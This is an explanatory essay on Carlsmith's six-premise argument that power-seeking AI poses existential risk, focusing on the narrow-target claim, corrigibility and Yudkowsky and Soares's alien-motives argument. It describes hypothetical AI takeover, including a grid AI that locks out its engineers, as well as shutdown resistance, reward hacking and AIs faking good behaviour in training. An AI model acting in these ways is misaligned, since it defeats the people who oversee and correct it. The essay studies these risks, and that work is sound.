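# The narrow-target claim in Carlsmith's six-premise argument about power-seeking AI

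## What are the six premises, and what does it mean to call aligned goals a narrow target?

Power-seeking AI is a hypothetical kind of AI that gains or keeps power over people in ways its designers did not intend, because power helps it reach its goals. Some researchers fear that such systems could one day permanently take control from humanity. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the argument for this fear into six premises that readers can check one by one. He put a probability on each premise and multiplied them to get about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070.

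Much of the worry about power-seeking AI draws on an older idea, the narrow-target claim, which holds that only a small fraction of the goals an AI could end up with would be good enough. If so, developers who do not take great care will probably produce an AI whose goals are not good enough. The claim is not one of Carlsmith's six premises, and it is harder than it looks to tell which of them depend on it.

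### The report and its six premises

Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that works on global health, farm animal welfare and risks from advanced AI. He had joined in 2019, when the organisation was setting up a team called Worldview Investigations to examine the beliefs behind its choice of causes. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls that the team wanted a thoughtful outsider with no trust in the organisation's staff to be able to follow the organisation's views on AI, and then either accept them or show where they go wrong. The forum post that released the report, *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, asked for feedback and described the views as "rough, unstable" and as Carlsmith's own rather than the institution's. He later cut the text to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*,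 published by Oxford University Press.

The argument concerns one type of system, which Carlsmith calls an APS system. The letters stand for three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, military or business strategy, and persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world.
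- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

An APS system can consist of many smaller systems working together, and it need not be superintelligent or match humans at everything. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, plans ahead but falls outside the definition because it models only the game.

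The six premises follow in plain words. The short labels come from Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critical study of the argument. By 2070:

1. **Possibility.** It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. **Incentives.** There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. **Alignment difficulty.** It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet in use, than to build APS systems that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
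4. **Power-seeking.** Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, together causing more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. **Disempowerment.** Some of this power-seeking will grow, in total, to the point where practically all of humanity permanently loses power.
6. **Catastrophe.** This loss of power will be an existential catastrophe.

The premise on alignment difficulty compares how hard it is to build safe systems with how hard it is to build unsafe ones that people would still want to deploy. It can be false even if safe systems are hard to build, as long as testing exposes the unsafe ones and nobody wants to deploy them. Carlsmith loosely follows the philosopher Toby Ord in using "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. Extinction would count, but so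 would people surviving in a world they no longer had any say in.

### Misaligned behaviour and PS-alignment

Carlsmith defines *misaligned behaviour* more narrowly than common usage does, as behaviour that designers did not intend and that comes from problems with the system's objectives rather than its competence. An AI that loses money trading shares because it misjudged a price has failed, but it was not misaligned if it was trying to make money for its owner. Carlsmith compares incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation, and misalignment to an employee stealing from the company.

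A system has *full alignment* if it shows no misaligned behaviour on any physically possible input, however unlikely. It has *practical alignment* if it shows none on the inputs it will actually receive. Neither standard requires the system to share all of its designer's values. For example, a cleaning robot can be fully aligned without having any information about its owner's politics.

Most misaligned behaviour would not threaten the whole future. In Carlsmith's example, an AI runs an electrical grid and, because its objectives are flawed, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. People may suffer badly, but the AI is not trying to gain more power or to stop anyone from switching it off. Carlsmith therefore defines a narrower property, *PS-alignment*, where PS stands for power-seeking. A fully PS-aligned system does not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any physically possible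 input, and a practically PS-aligned system does not do so on any input it will actually receive. The premise on alignment difficulty is about practical PS-alignment, the weakest of these standards.

The hypothesis of *instrumental convergence* connects misalignment in general with power-seeking in particular. Because power helps with almost any objective, Carlsmith expects that if an APS system makes plans in pursuit of problematic objectives, then by default it would also seek power on some possible inputs.

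### From six credences to one number

A credence is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes something. Each of Carlsmith's credences assumes that all the earlier premises are true, and this is what allows him to multiply them. (Thorstad drops the conditions and treats the premises as free-standing claims, which suits his purpose but would not suit the arithmetic.)

| Premise | Carlsmith's credence, given the earlier premises | Running product |
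|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Power-seeking | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65 percent for possibility is a forecast about technology, which Carlsmith based partly on his colleagues' research, including a model by Ajeya Cotra that gave more than 65 percent to "transformative" AI by 2070. He gives incentives 80 percent mainly because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be useful, or even necessary, for many tasks that people want done. The other 20 percent covers the possibility that collections of specialised tools will do those tasks instead.

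Carlsmith was much less sure about the difficulty of alignment. He expected full PS-alignment to be very hard to achieve, at least with methods like current machine learning, where developers select for measured performance without directly controlling or understanding a system's objectives. He was less pessimistic about practical PS-alignment. He thought strong selection against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, and ordinary testing might expose many of the remaining problems before deployment. He therefore gave the premise that alignment is difficult a probability of 40 percent.

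The figure rises again, to 65 percent, for high-impact power-seeking. If dangerous systems are easier to build than safe ones and still tempting to deploy, Carlsmith expected less responsible actors to deploy them and others to feel pressure to follow. He weighed this against the likelihood that smaller accidents would come first and put people on their guard. He gave disempowerment 40 percent, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control. The 95 percent for catastrophe is the highest of the six figures and the least examined. Carlsmith wrote that he had not thought about that premise very much.

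He would have raised the total by "a percentage point or two" to allow for power-seeking disasters that do not fit all six premises, such as one caused by a system that falls short of the APS definition. He also asked readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. When he used low and high estimates for every premise, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and he acknowledged that multiplying probabilities across many premises can bias the result.

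In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report that raised his overall probability, still for 2070, from 5 percent to more than 10 percent. The note gives no new credences for the separate premises, so it does not show which of them had changed. Shorter timelines alone could explain only part of the rise, because even if both possibility and incentives were certain, the other four credences would multiply to just under 10 percent. Unless he had become almost certain of those two premises, he must also have raised his credence in at least one of the later ones or his allowance for scenarios outside the six.

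Carlsmith's next figure, from November 2025, is vaguer. As he left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of the Claude models at the AI company Anthropic, he wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire future of the human species. This is compatible with his 2022 figure, but it can't be treated as a revision because it has no end date and he did not derive it from the six premises.

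### Size of the target, fragility and aim

Talk of a narrow target usually goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. He thinks the future will be good only if someone steers it towards a quite specific set of human values, and that getting those values even slightly wrong might lose everything. In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith (2024) suspects that this view still influences the debate in the background, leading people to assume, before they look at any details, that aligning a superintelligence takes extreme precision. People who talk of a narrow target tend to combine at least three separate claims.

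One is about the *size of the target*: few of the goals an AI could end up with are acceptable. Whether this is true depends heavily on what "acceptable" means. Thorstad imagines a system that slightly overvalues situations in which humans drink green tea. Its goals are not quite what people want, so it is misaligned by a strict definition, but nobody would expect it to overthrow humanity for that reason. The target is tiny if only perfect goals are acceptable, but it may well include the green-tea system's goals if they only have to avoid catastrophe.

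Carlsmith defines value *fragility* as the claim that, if two agents have slightly different values, a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values will by default be worth little by the other's. The intensity matters because two similar sets of values can recommend much the same conduct in ordinary life and diverge only when someone with enormous power pushes one of them to its limit. By "values" he means those an agent would endorse after ideal reflection. He separates fragility from the question of whether different people would reach the same values by reflecting. A wide range of starting points could lead to one endpoint, even if a slightly different endpoint would be a disaster.

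The third claim is about *aim*, or how precisely developers can give an AI the goals they have in mind. This is an engineering question that reflection on human values won't settle. The answer depends on training methods, testing and how well people understand what goes on inside a trained system.

A small target, fragility and poor aim can each occur without the other two, as ordering a birthday cake shows. Suppose a bakery offers two hundred cakes and the guest of honour likes only the lemon one. The target is small, but a lemon cake with a little too much sugar is still good, and the baker reliably makes what customers order. Now suppose the guest likes every cake but has a severe nut allergy. Nearly all the cakes are nut-free, so the target is large, and the baker is just as reliable. But the target is fragile, because a spoonful of ground almonds in the batter would make an excellent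 cake dangerous. Finally, suppose the guest has no allergy and likes every cake, but the baker mishears every order. The baker's aim is poor, but the guest will enjoy whichever cake arrives.

The same separations are possible with AI. Human values could be very fragile and the target still large, because an acceptable AI need not run the future on anybody's values. Carlsmith mentions systems that shut down in a controlled way, or ask people for guidance, whenever they meet an input their designers did not plan for. Most conceivable goals could also be useless or dangerous even if near misses are fairly harmless. His example is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. He finds it unclear how much optimisation it would take before such a system went badly wrong. Developers with poor aim might never give an AI exactly the goals they wanted,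 yet always give it tolerable ones.

So a small target does not by itself make a miss likely. The lemon cake was one in two hundred, and the baker got it right every time. Estimating the probability of a miss also requires a view about how accurate the aim is. To conclude that a miss would lead to catastrophe, one needs something like fragility or a reason to expect that the AI will seek power.

### Where the claim could matter among the premises

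The narrow-target claim barely affects the premises about possibility and incentives. An APS system has objectives by definition, but those objectives can be anything, and companies will want such systems if they are useful. However, Carlsmith notes that the dangers of planning, strategically aware systems might push developers towards other designs, and a developer who believed the target was very narrow would feel that push more strongly. If anything, this makes the premise on incentives slightly less likely to be true, which slightly weakens the argument for catastrophe.

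The narrow-target claim could bear on each of the other four premises in a different way. It fits most naturally with alignment difficulty, since a small target and poor aim together would make safe systems hard to build. Thorstad reports that defenders of this premise appeal to the difficulty of finding useful goals for which power would not be valuable, which is a claim about the size of a target. For the power-seeking premise, the question is whether goals that are only slightly wrong would give an AI reason to cause something as drastic as a trillion dollars of damage. Fragility may also matter for disempowerment. Carlsmith points out that if slightly different values lead to very different futures, a world under human control could look poor by the AI's values, which would give it more to gain from taking over. Fragility bears most directly on the catastrophe premise, which concerns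 how much a future shaped by the AI's goals would be worth after a takeover.

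## How close to human values must a safe AI's goals be?

The size of the target depends on what a safe AI has to get right. If it must want exactly what people want, almost every goal it could have will fall outside the target. If it only has to refrain from taking power in the situations it actually encounters, many odd, crude or slightly faulty goals would be good enough.

Some writers on AI risk have assumed the more demanding version, that a safe AI must share human values. Carlsmith quotes a 2015 talk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every kind of thinking. Bostrom argued that people could not keep such a system confined forever, so it would have to be "fundamentally on our side because it shares our values".

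Full alignment, as Carlsmith defines it, doesn't require a system to have the right answer to every question about what matters. A system can shut down or ask for guidance when it meets an unplanned input. To do this safely, it must recognise when it has gone beyond its designers' plans and have a safe way to stop. Neither is trivial (a power station that switches itself off in a blizzard could kill people), but both are much easier to specify than the whole of human values.

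Full alignment is also less demanding than Yudkowsky's "omnipotence test", which an AI passes only if it would stay safe after suddenly knowing every fact and being able to bring about any outcome it chose. Small flaws in its goals would then matter enormously, because nothing would limit how far it could pursue them. Carlsmith asks only how a system with its actual abilities responds to information that reaches it through the intended channels. He doubts that there is a definite answer to how an omnipotent version of his mother's dog would behave, or an omnipotent version of an AI system such as the game-playing program MuZero. He also doesn't count it against a system's alignment if someone could make it dangerous by tampering with its internal workings, just as a soldier can be loyal even if brain surgery could make him disloyal.

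Developers could also build an AI that tries to do what a person wants without giving it the same wishes. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI "intent aligned" with someone if it is trying to do what that person wants. If such an AI believed that its user wanted apples and then learned that the user preferred oranges, it would switch to collecting oranges, while an AI that simply wanted apples would keep collecting apples. Carlsmith thinks intent alignment is a promising route to full alignment, though not the only one.

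### One electrical grid, four standards

In Carlsmith's electrical-grid example, a flawed AI supplies electricity to town A but not town B during certain storms. Whether this AI is inside the target depends on which standard defines the target and on details that the basic example leaves open.

If the standard is to share human values exactly, the AI would fail even if it supplied both towns perfectly, because its goals don't cover friendship, music or how a society should treat its elderly. It also fails full alignment, because it abandons town B in storms that are physically possible, and the engineers did not intend that.

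Full PS-alignment depends on what the AI would do to keep town A supplied. If it would only ever redirect electricity, it passes, however badly town B suffers. It fails if, in any possible storm, it would hack into other computers to improve its calculations or resist engineers who tried to take it off the grid. Practical PS-alignment depends only on what the AI does in the storms that actually come. The AI passes if it would start hacking only in a kind of storm that comes once in ten thousand years, and no such storm comes while it is running.

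If instrumental convergence holds, a strategically aware planner with this kind of flaw would not be fully PS-aligned by default. But Carlsmith describes two ways it still could be. Given its objectives, it might rate power-seeking plans so badly that it always rejects them. Or it might never consider such plans, perhaps because training discouraged them. He calls the second "a delicate dance", since the AI would know enough about the world to see that power would help, yet would have to overlook that fact every time it made a plan.

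| Version of the grid AI | Shares human values exactly | Full alignment | Full PS-alignment | Practical PS-alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies both towns, and asks the engineers if something unplanned happens | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Abandons town B in certain storms, but would never seek power | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Abandons town B, and would hack other computers in an extreme storm that never comes | No | No | No | Yes |
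| Abandons town B, and hacks other computers when the extreme storm comes | No | No | No | No |
| Has perfect values, and takes over the grid without permission | Yes | No | No | No |

The two versions that would hack other computers have the same goals and differ only in the weather they encounter. Under practical PS-alignment, then, the share of possible goals that is good enough depends on how capable the AI is and what situations it will face.

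### Good values without permission

Full alignment guarantees full PS-alignment, which in turn guarantees practical PS-alignment. Even an AI that shared human values exactly could fail all three of these standards.

Suppose the grid AI cares about both towns as their wisest residents would. It notices that the engineers make mistakes and the town councils quarrel, and that it could save lives if nobody could overrule it, so it locks the engineers out. Instrumental convergence applies here too, because power is as useful for good goals as for bad ones. In his 2024 notes on value fragility, Carlsmith observed that some conceptions of alignment seem to involve a "benign" takeover by a superintelligence whose values are exactly right.

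In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), Carlsmith doubts the objection that an AI with perfect values would see that following human instructions leads to the best results. He thinks that if the AI could easily take over without breaking any moral rule it cared about, leaving fallible and quarrelling humans in charge would probably not give it an equally good chance of the best outcome.

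Misaligned behaviour, by definition, comes from problems with an AI's objectives, so someone could argue that a takeover by an AI with perfect values would be unintended but not misaligned. That AI would then pass every test in the table. It seems more natural to say that objectives are a problem for the engineers if they lead an AI to lock the engineers out. Carlsmith avoids this difficulty in his 2025 essay by using the term *rogue behaviour*, which covers taking over the world and resisting shutdown or changes to one's values, whatever the AI's reasons, and so can apply to an AI with perfect values.

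How much harm a near miss does therefore depends on what the developer was aiming for. If a developer tries to give an AI perfect values and narrowly fails, the AI may take over the world and run it on slightly wrong ones. A narrow failure to make an AI do a limited job under supervision may instead result in an AI that neglects town B in a storm.

### Safe objectives and safe inputs

Carlsmith divides achieving practical PS-alignment into two tasks. Designers must give the system objectives that do not lead to misaligned power-seeking on some set of inputs, which he calls X. They and other decision-makers must then make sure the system receives only inputs in X. The larger X is, the less they need to restrict the inputs. With full PS-alignment, no restriction is necessary because X includes every physically possible input.

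Suppose tests show the grid AI behaving well in winds up to 150 kilometres per hour and trying to acquire extra computing power in anything stronger. The engineers could train it further until it behaves well in stronger winds, which would enlarge X. Or they could leave its goals alone and switch to manual control whenever forecasters predict winds above 150, which would keep its inputs within X. Manual control is an easy solution if such winds come once a decade and the forecasts are good, but it fails if the AI can tamper with the forecasts.

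Developers can also make more goals safe by limiting an AI's capabilities, the options available in its environment, or how far into the future its goals extend.

An AI that cares only about tonight's electricity supply has little reason to spend a year building influence over the energy ministry. Carlsmith notes that a short time horizon is a fairly coarse property, so developers may be able to produce it and check for it even if they can't choose an AI's goals precisely. However, people and institutions will want to automate long-term projects, and training an AI on tasks with many steps may give it long-term goals by default. Even an AI with only short-term goals could do a lot of damage in one evening if it were sufficiently capable.

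Limiting an AI's capabilities can make bad goals less dangerous. An AI that excels at cancer research but is poor at hacking, persuasion and military strategy could have quite bad goals and little ability to act on them. People can predict and correct a weaker system more easily, and the system has more reason to cooperate because a rebellion would probably fail. But there is demand for general-purpose systems, just as people prefer a phone to a separate torch, camera and microphone. An AI may also learn new skills on the job, and even specialised systems can be dangerous, since one skilled only in science could still design a virus. There are also strong incentives to build more capable systems, so a method that works only on weak ones will soon be out of date.

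To show how an AI's surroundings affect its safety, Carlsmith compares it to a contractor who wants money for himself. His employer pays him, keeps him out of the company bank account and relies on the law to deter theft, so the two can work together without sharing goals. Developers could likewise deny an AI internet access, reward it for cooperating, or make it likely that they would catch it breaking the rules. But if the contractor were a much better hacker, the bank account might no longer be secure. It also helps if an AI is used in situations similar to those in which people have already watched it behave well. The situations can never be identical, because the world changes, partly through the AI's own actions, and because having real influence is itself a new situation that a sophisticated AI might recognise.

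So these measures widen the target most for weak systems and least for powerful ones. Carlsmith thinks some combination of them might work, and that they might help people discover better methods even if they don't work at the highest levels of capability. But he still calls it "an extremely dangerous game" to control powerful agents that would seize power given certain opportunities.

### The argument from alien motives

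Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares are much more pessimistic. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that training will give AIs alien motives and that, in a superintelligence, such motives would be fatal. Carlsmith reconstructs their central argument in roughly four steps:

1. Anything like current methods will produce AIs with a complex tangle of strange drives, which happened to earn high rewards in training.
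2. What such an AI wants most is a world that people would consider practically worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI of this kind would be able to take over the world and reshape it to suit those drives.
4. Therefore, if people build superintelligence with such methods, it will take over and produce a practically worthless world.

The first step rests on the idea that rewarding a behaviour does not determine the motive behind it. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare this to natural selection, which favoured humans who left descendants but gave them desires for things like sex and high-calorie food. In the ancestral environment, satisfying those desires tended to result in children. Technology later produced condoms and ice cream, which let people satisfy the same desires without reproducing. Similarly, an AI's drives might lead to good behaviour until it has new options.

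Getting from strange drives to a takeover requires a further argument. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares write that if an AI has a huge mix of preferences, "at least one is likely to be open-ended". The AI could then always satisfy that preference slightly better by using a little more matter and energy. On this view, one such preference is enough, even if all the others are harmless.

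Carlsmith sees this as a new version of an older argument from value fragility, with "alien" in place of "not exactly right". Yudkowsky distinguishes the two, and said in a comment that the book does not press the fragility thesis very hard because current technology is so poor that "we're not likely to get that kind of close miss". He expects an AI to learn parts of the intended goals roughly right in training, but expects the outcome it would most prefer to be far from anything its developers hoped for.

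The book's case therefore relies more on poor aim than on the danger of near misses. To answer it, critics have to show that the aim is better than Yudkowsky thinks, or that even an AI with very strange motives could be safe. Showing that small errors in an AI's values are harmless would not be enough.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith mostly tries to show that an AI with strange motives could be safe. He has some doubts about whether the motives will be so strange, because developers first train AIs on huge amounts of human writing, which gives them concepts like honesty and helpfulness early on. Natural selection, by contrast, could not give early humans the goal of maximising their genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. He still thinks strange motives are plausible enough to assume for the sake of argument. He also accepts that if an immensely powerful AI pursued slightly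 wrong long-term goals, the result would be worth almost nothing to people.

Carlsmith denies that developers need to build an AI whose long-term goals they would be happy to see it pursue without limit. Yudkowsky calls that kind of AI a *sovereign*. Its goals are exactly what people would want on reflection, so it is safe even if nobody can stop it. The alternative is a *corrigible* AI, which has imperfect goals but does not try to take over. Many writers use the word more specifically for an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. Carlsmith wants something close to this, an AI that follows instructions and doesn't go rogue. By his account, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigibility is the better aim for now, but expect attempts at it to fail as well. The dispute is therefore about whether corrigibility is also a narrow target.

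Carlsmith thinks the target is wider mainly because corrigibility can rest on motives about actions, whereas long-term goals are about outcomes, which power helps to bring about. An AI with a rule against lying would refuse to lie today even if that led it to tell five lies later, because it applies the rule to each action and isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number it will tell. An AI that treated instructions in the same way would shut down when told to, even though it could then follow no further instructions.

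He argues that such motives can be a little off without becoming dangerous. Suppose two AIs are identical except that one cares about honesty and the other about a slightly different concept, "schmonesty". Both behave honestly in every test, and neither is pretending. The schmonest AI would act dishonestly in some situations, but those need not include the ones in which it could seize power. People's concepts of honesty also differ in far-fetched cases, and people can still reasonably trust one another in unfamiliar situations.

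Carlsmith makes a similar comparison with software that recognises cats in photographs. A doctored image can make the software give an answer that no human would, which suggests that it does not identify cats as people do, but it may still be reliable on ordinary photographs it has never seen. Creating the most cat-like image possible would be a harder test, because a search for extremes is likely to find where the software's concept differs from the human one. Carlsmith thinks that rejecting forbidden actions is more like sorting photographs, while running the whole future according to one set of values is more like creating the most cat-like image. Even if an AI did search for the most schmonest action possible, he sees no general reason for that action to involve taking over the world.

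Carlsmith calls an input dangerous if it gives the AI a real opportunity to go rogue. This leads to a more modest standard for safety, which is that the AI must either follow its instructions or fail in a way that isn't catastrophic on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. An AI that gained access to a bank's computers and began to produce nonsense, for example, would be useless to its owner but would not have seized anything. The standard is very close to practical PS-alignment. Carlsmith argues that alien motives imply strange behaviour on some inputs, but that the book does too little to show that these will include the dangerous ones or that the strange behaviour will be a grab for power.

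He adds that people have argued for the fragility of value, but he has not seen a comparable argument for the fragility of corrigibility. Such an argument would have to show that if an AI's criteria for choosing actions differed slightly from safe ones, but produced the same behaviour in every test, they would probably lead to catastrophic power-seeking in use.

Carlsmith acknowledges several difficulties. Users will sometimes want an AI to achieve long-term results, such as making money over ten years, and its rules will get in the way. An AI that may not lie might find a way to take over without lying, which researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. If the rule against lying has too little weight, the AI may lie when the stakes are high, but if it has too much, the AI may avoid anything resembling a lie so strictly that it is no longer useful. These problems would arise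 even if the AI understood lying exactly as people do. Alien concepts make them worse, because people will find it harder to predict how the AI will apply them.

The comparison with photographs is also weakest on reliability, which matters most. A program that misidentifies one cat in a thousand is excellent. But if an AI has a 99.9 percent chance of rejecting each opportunity to go rogue, and it meets a thousand independent opportunities, the chance that it rejects them all is only about 37 percent. Carlsmith accepts that an AI that might destroy the world has to be far more reliable than an image classifier. He replies that if failures are occasional, most copies of the AI would still be following instructions and could help to deal with the few that went rogue. That is plausible if no single copy can do irreversible damage and the copies do not all fail in the same situation.

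### What inputs would a superintelligent AI face?

One objection, from readers defending the book in comments beneath Carlsmith's essay, is that past behaviour is a poor guide to what a very intelligent AI will do. An AI that cared only about maximising its reward would behave well while it could not escape human control, but might well stop once it could. Its good record on safe inputs would then be little evidence of how it would behave on dangerous ones. Carlsmith's argument is most vulnerable here, and he says he is very worried about AIs that behave well in order to mislead their testers. He thinks alien motives are one obvious source of such deception, because a strange long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme. But he takes the book's central argument to be about AIs that go wrong in new situations without having deceived anyone, and his reply mainly addresses that.

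Another objection in the comments is that training may not produce deep commitments to rules. People keep to rules partly because they care about their self-image, whereas developers mostly reward AIs for getting results. An AI's commitment to a rule might then be superficial, and it would treat the rule as an obstacle to whatever it was trying to achieve. The suggested alternative is an AI whose main goal is to keep its *principal*, the person or group it works for, informed and in control. Following instructions would then serve the AI's main goal instead of restraining it. This target differs from the one Carlsmith favours, but it would not require an exact copy of human values either.

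Other critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are more optimistic. The review *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* suggests that developers are already close to being able to build corrigible AI, and that the largest obstacle is finding out how corrigible a given system is. Even if that is right, the obstacle is serious, because engineers who can't tell under what conditions an AI will stop behaving well won't know which inputs to keep away from it.

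In the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that current AIs are strange mostly in extreme cases. They answer, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, that a superintelligent AI would "constantly be in situations that are radically unlike its training environment" because it would be more intelligent and have more options. If so, developers could make its objectives safe on every input they had tested and still have little idea how it would behave in use.

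Carlsmith finds this plausible but not inevitable. Developers could increase an AI's intelligence only in settings where it has no opportunity to go rogue before or after the increase. They could then train and test it at its new level of ability before giving it any real power. It would still eventually have to move from safe inputs to dangerous ones, but that change might be small. His earlier essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* argues that this step becomes much easier if the AI already follows instructions on safe inputs and is not faking its good behaviour.

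Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion requires that the unfamiliar inputs a superintelligent AI meets include real opportunities for takeover. An AI working on new mathematics is far from its training data, but that doesn't by itself give it a way to take over. They must also assume that the AI's strange drives will make it use those opportunities instead of doing something merely odd, and that it will have so many routes to power that neither its own rules nor outside restrictions can close them all.

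Carlsmith's assumptions concern the developers as well as the AI. Developers must be able to recognise dangerous inputs in advance, keep the AI away from them until testing is complete, and learn enough from safe inputs to predict how it will respond to dangerous ones. They must also be willing to work in this order. For example, a company that makes its AI more intelligent while it is connected to the internet has skipped the step meant to keep the change small.

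These assumptions are easier to believe about a moderately capable AI than about a superintelligence, which might notice opportunities that its testers missed. Carlsmith places most of his hope in systems of intermediate ability. He wants them to help find better methods so that nobody has to rely on superintelligences with alien motives, a prospect he finds extremely frightening. APS systems need not be superintelligent, so the premise on alignment difficulty covers some systems for which his wide target is realistic and others for which the target may be nearly as narrow as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

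## How does the narrow-target claim support the premise that alignment is much harder?

The premise on alignment difficulty is that a safe APS system would be much harder to build than a dangerous one that still looks attractive enough to deploy. Because this is a comparison, the premise could be false even if the target is as narrow as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

Carlsmith uses house-cleaning robots to show why it matters whether misaligned systems are attractive to deploy. If developers can't give such robots the right objectives, he expects the result to be companies having trouble making money from them, rather than a wave of robots killing people's cats.

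Suppose developers could build a thousand different APS systems, of which only ten would be safe. If testing exposes 985 of the 990 dangerous ones, then ten safe systems and five dangerous ones pass. Developers who tried designs at random would find a safe system once in a hundred attempts on average, and a dangerous one that passes the tests once in two hundred. If testing exposes only 90 of the dangerous systems, 900 pass, and developers would find these 90 times as often as safe ones. The target is equally small in both cases, but many more of the systems outside it look fine in the second.

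Carlsmith has a general reason to expect safety to be the harder task, because it is a requirement on top of making something work. It is easier to write an email program than a secure one, and easier to start a nuclear chain reaction than to build a safe reactor. This would be true however many goals were acceptable, but it shows only that safe systems are harder to build, not that they are much harder.

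The other half of the comparison also affects Carlsmith's estimate. In an appendix, he gives the premise 35 percent instead of 40 when he doesn't assume strong incentives to build APS systems. The estimate drops because a flawed system is then less likely to be attractive enough to deploy, not because of the target's size.

### Proxy objectives

Developers often give an AI a proxy objective, something that usually accompanies what they want but can be achieved without it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers wanted an AI to complete a boat race and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over. People respond to proxies in much the same way. If a town tries to reduce the number of cobras by paying for dead ones, some residents will start breeding cobras.

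Such mistakes are generally easy to fix in weak systems. Carlsmith expects this to get harder as systems improve, because advanced AI is useful largely for finding solutions that people wouldn't think of. If developers can't foresee a solution, they can't easily foresee how it will satisfy the proxy while defeating the purpose behind it.

It would help if the AI understood what people want, but that would not be enough to align it. Carlsmith expects capable systems to understand this fairly well anyway. An AI trained to get bananas might learn exactly what its developers mean by good behaviour, and behave well whenever they rewarded it with bananas, while caring only about bananas. The difficulty is making an AI pursue the intended objective for its own sake.

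Carlsmith also doesn't think the main difficulty is putting human values into words. Some developers write objectives by hand, but most now shape them through training, and future developers might edit a network directly or state a goal in English. Whatever method they use has to provide enough information to produce the intended behaviour in new situations.

The boat that drives in circles does little to support the premise, since nobody would want to deploy it. Human ratings are a more worrying proxy. If people reward behaviour they rate highly, and the AI is too sophisticated for them to understand or can hide what it is doing, training may produce behaviour that only looks good. This failure would make the system both misaligned and attractive to deploy.

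Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified objectives, but no case in which the result was catastrophic. To cause large-scale harm, a faulty goal would have to be subtle enough that people still deployed the system where the stakes were high, and then diverge extremely from what they intended. One of Hadshar's examples meets the first condition. A healthcare system deployed in 2019 used the predicted cost of patients' care as a proxy for how ill they were. Less money was spent on Black patients because they had unequal access to care, so the system rated them as less sick than white patients, even when they had more chronic illnesses. The fault was harmful and easy to miss, but the system wasn't seeking power. Carlsmith likewise treats the kinds of power-seeking, if any, that would follow from an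 AI learning to mislead the people who rate it as a further question.

The argument from proxies depends very little on the narrow-target claim. Suppose 990 out of a thousand possible goals were acceptable, but a company rewarded its AI for pursuing one of the other ten. The company would miss the target, despite its size, because it rewarded an unacceptable goal.

### The maze and the green arrow

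Even a perfect measure of good behaviour would not determine the goal behind it, because current training mostly selects systems that score well without setting their objectives directly. Carlsmith borrows an example from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, in which developers train an AI to reach the exit of a maze, and every exit has a green arrow beside it. The AI could learn to look for either the exit or green arrows, and would score equally well. The developers would discover the difference only in a maze where the arrow was not beside the exit.

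Carlsmith also mentions, second-hand, an experiment in which Ackley and Littman simulated evolution in a world where trees hid agents from predators. The agents became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave the trees.

Carlsmith treats how often this will happen as an open empirical question, but he gives reasons to take it seriously. A proxy goal may be simpler than the intended one and so easier to learn. It may also provide faster feedback. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to make a long series of correct moves to find the keys and leave a level, so an AI rewarded only for leaving gets too little feedback to learn from. It does better with an extra, curiosity-like reward for seeing things it couldn't predict.

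Simplicity and fast feedback both affect which goals training favours. They could lead an AI to the wrong goal even if only one wrong goal were available, as in the maze. So they too are problems of aim, whereas Carlsmith's other reason depends on how many goals there are.

### Footnote 102

The narrow-target claim appears in the third bullet point of section 4.3.1.2, apparently the only place in the report where Carlsmith cites it outright. He observes that many objectives would give an AI an instrumental reason to behave well in training. An AI that wants almost anything in the long term, and understands its situation, can see that doing well in training leads to deployment and so to more power. Few objectives involve wanting to behave well for its own sake, so one might expect selection for good behaviour to produce AIs that behave well for instrumental reasons.

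In footnote 102 he adds a quotation from Paul Christiano. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, gave as one reason to be scared that a wide variety of goals could lead an AI to seek influence, whereas the goal its developers intend is "a narrower target". (The footnote dates this to 2018, but the essay appeared in March 2019.)

Spelled out, the inference runs roughly as follows:

1. Training selects AIs that behave well on the inputs they meet in training.
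2. Many different goals would give a strategically aware AI an instrumental reason to behave well on those inputs.
3. Few goals involve caring about good behaviour for its own sake.
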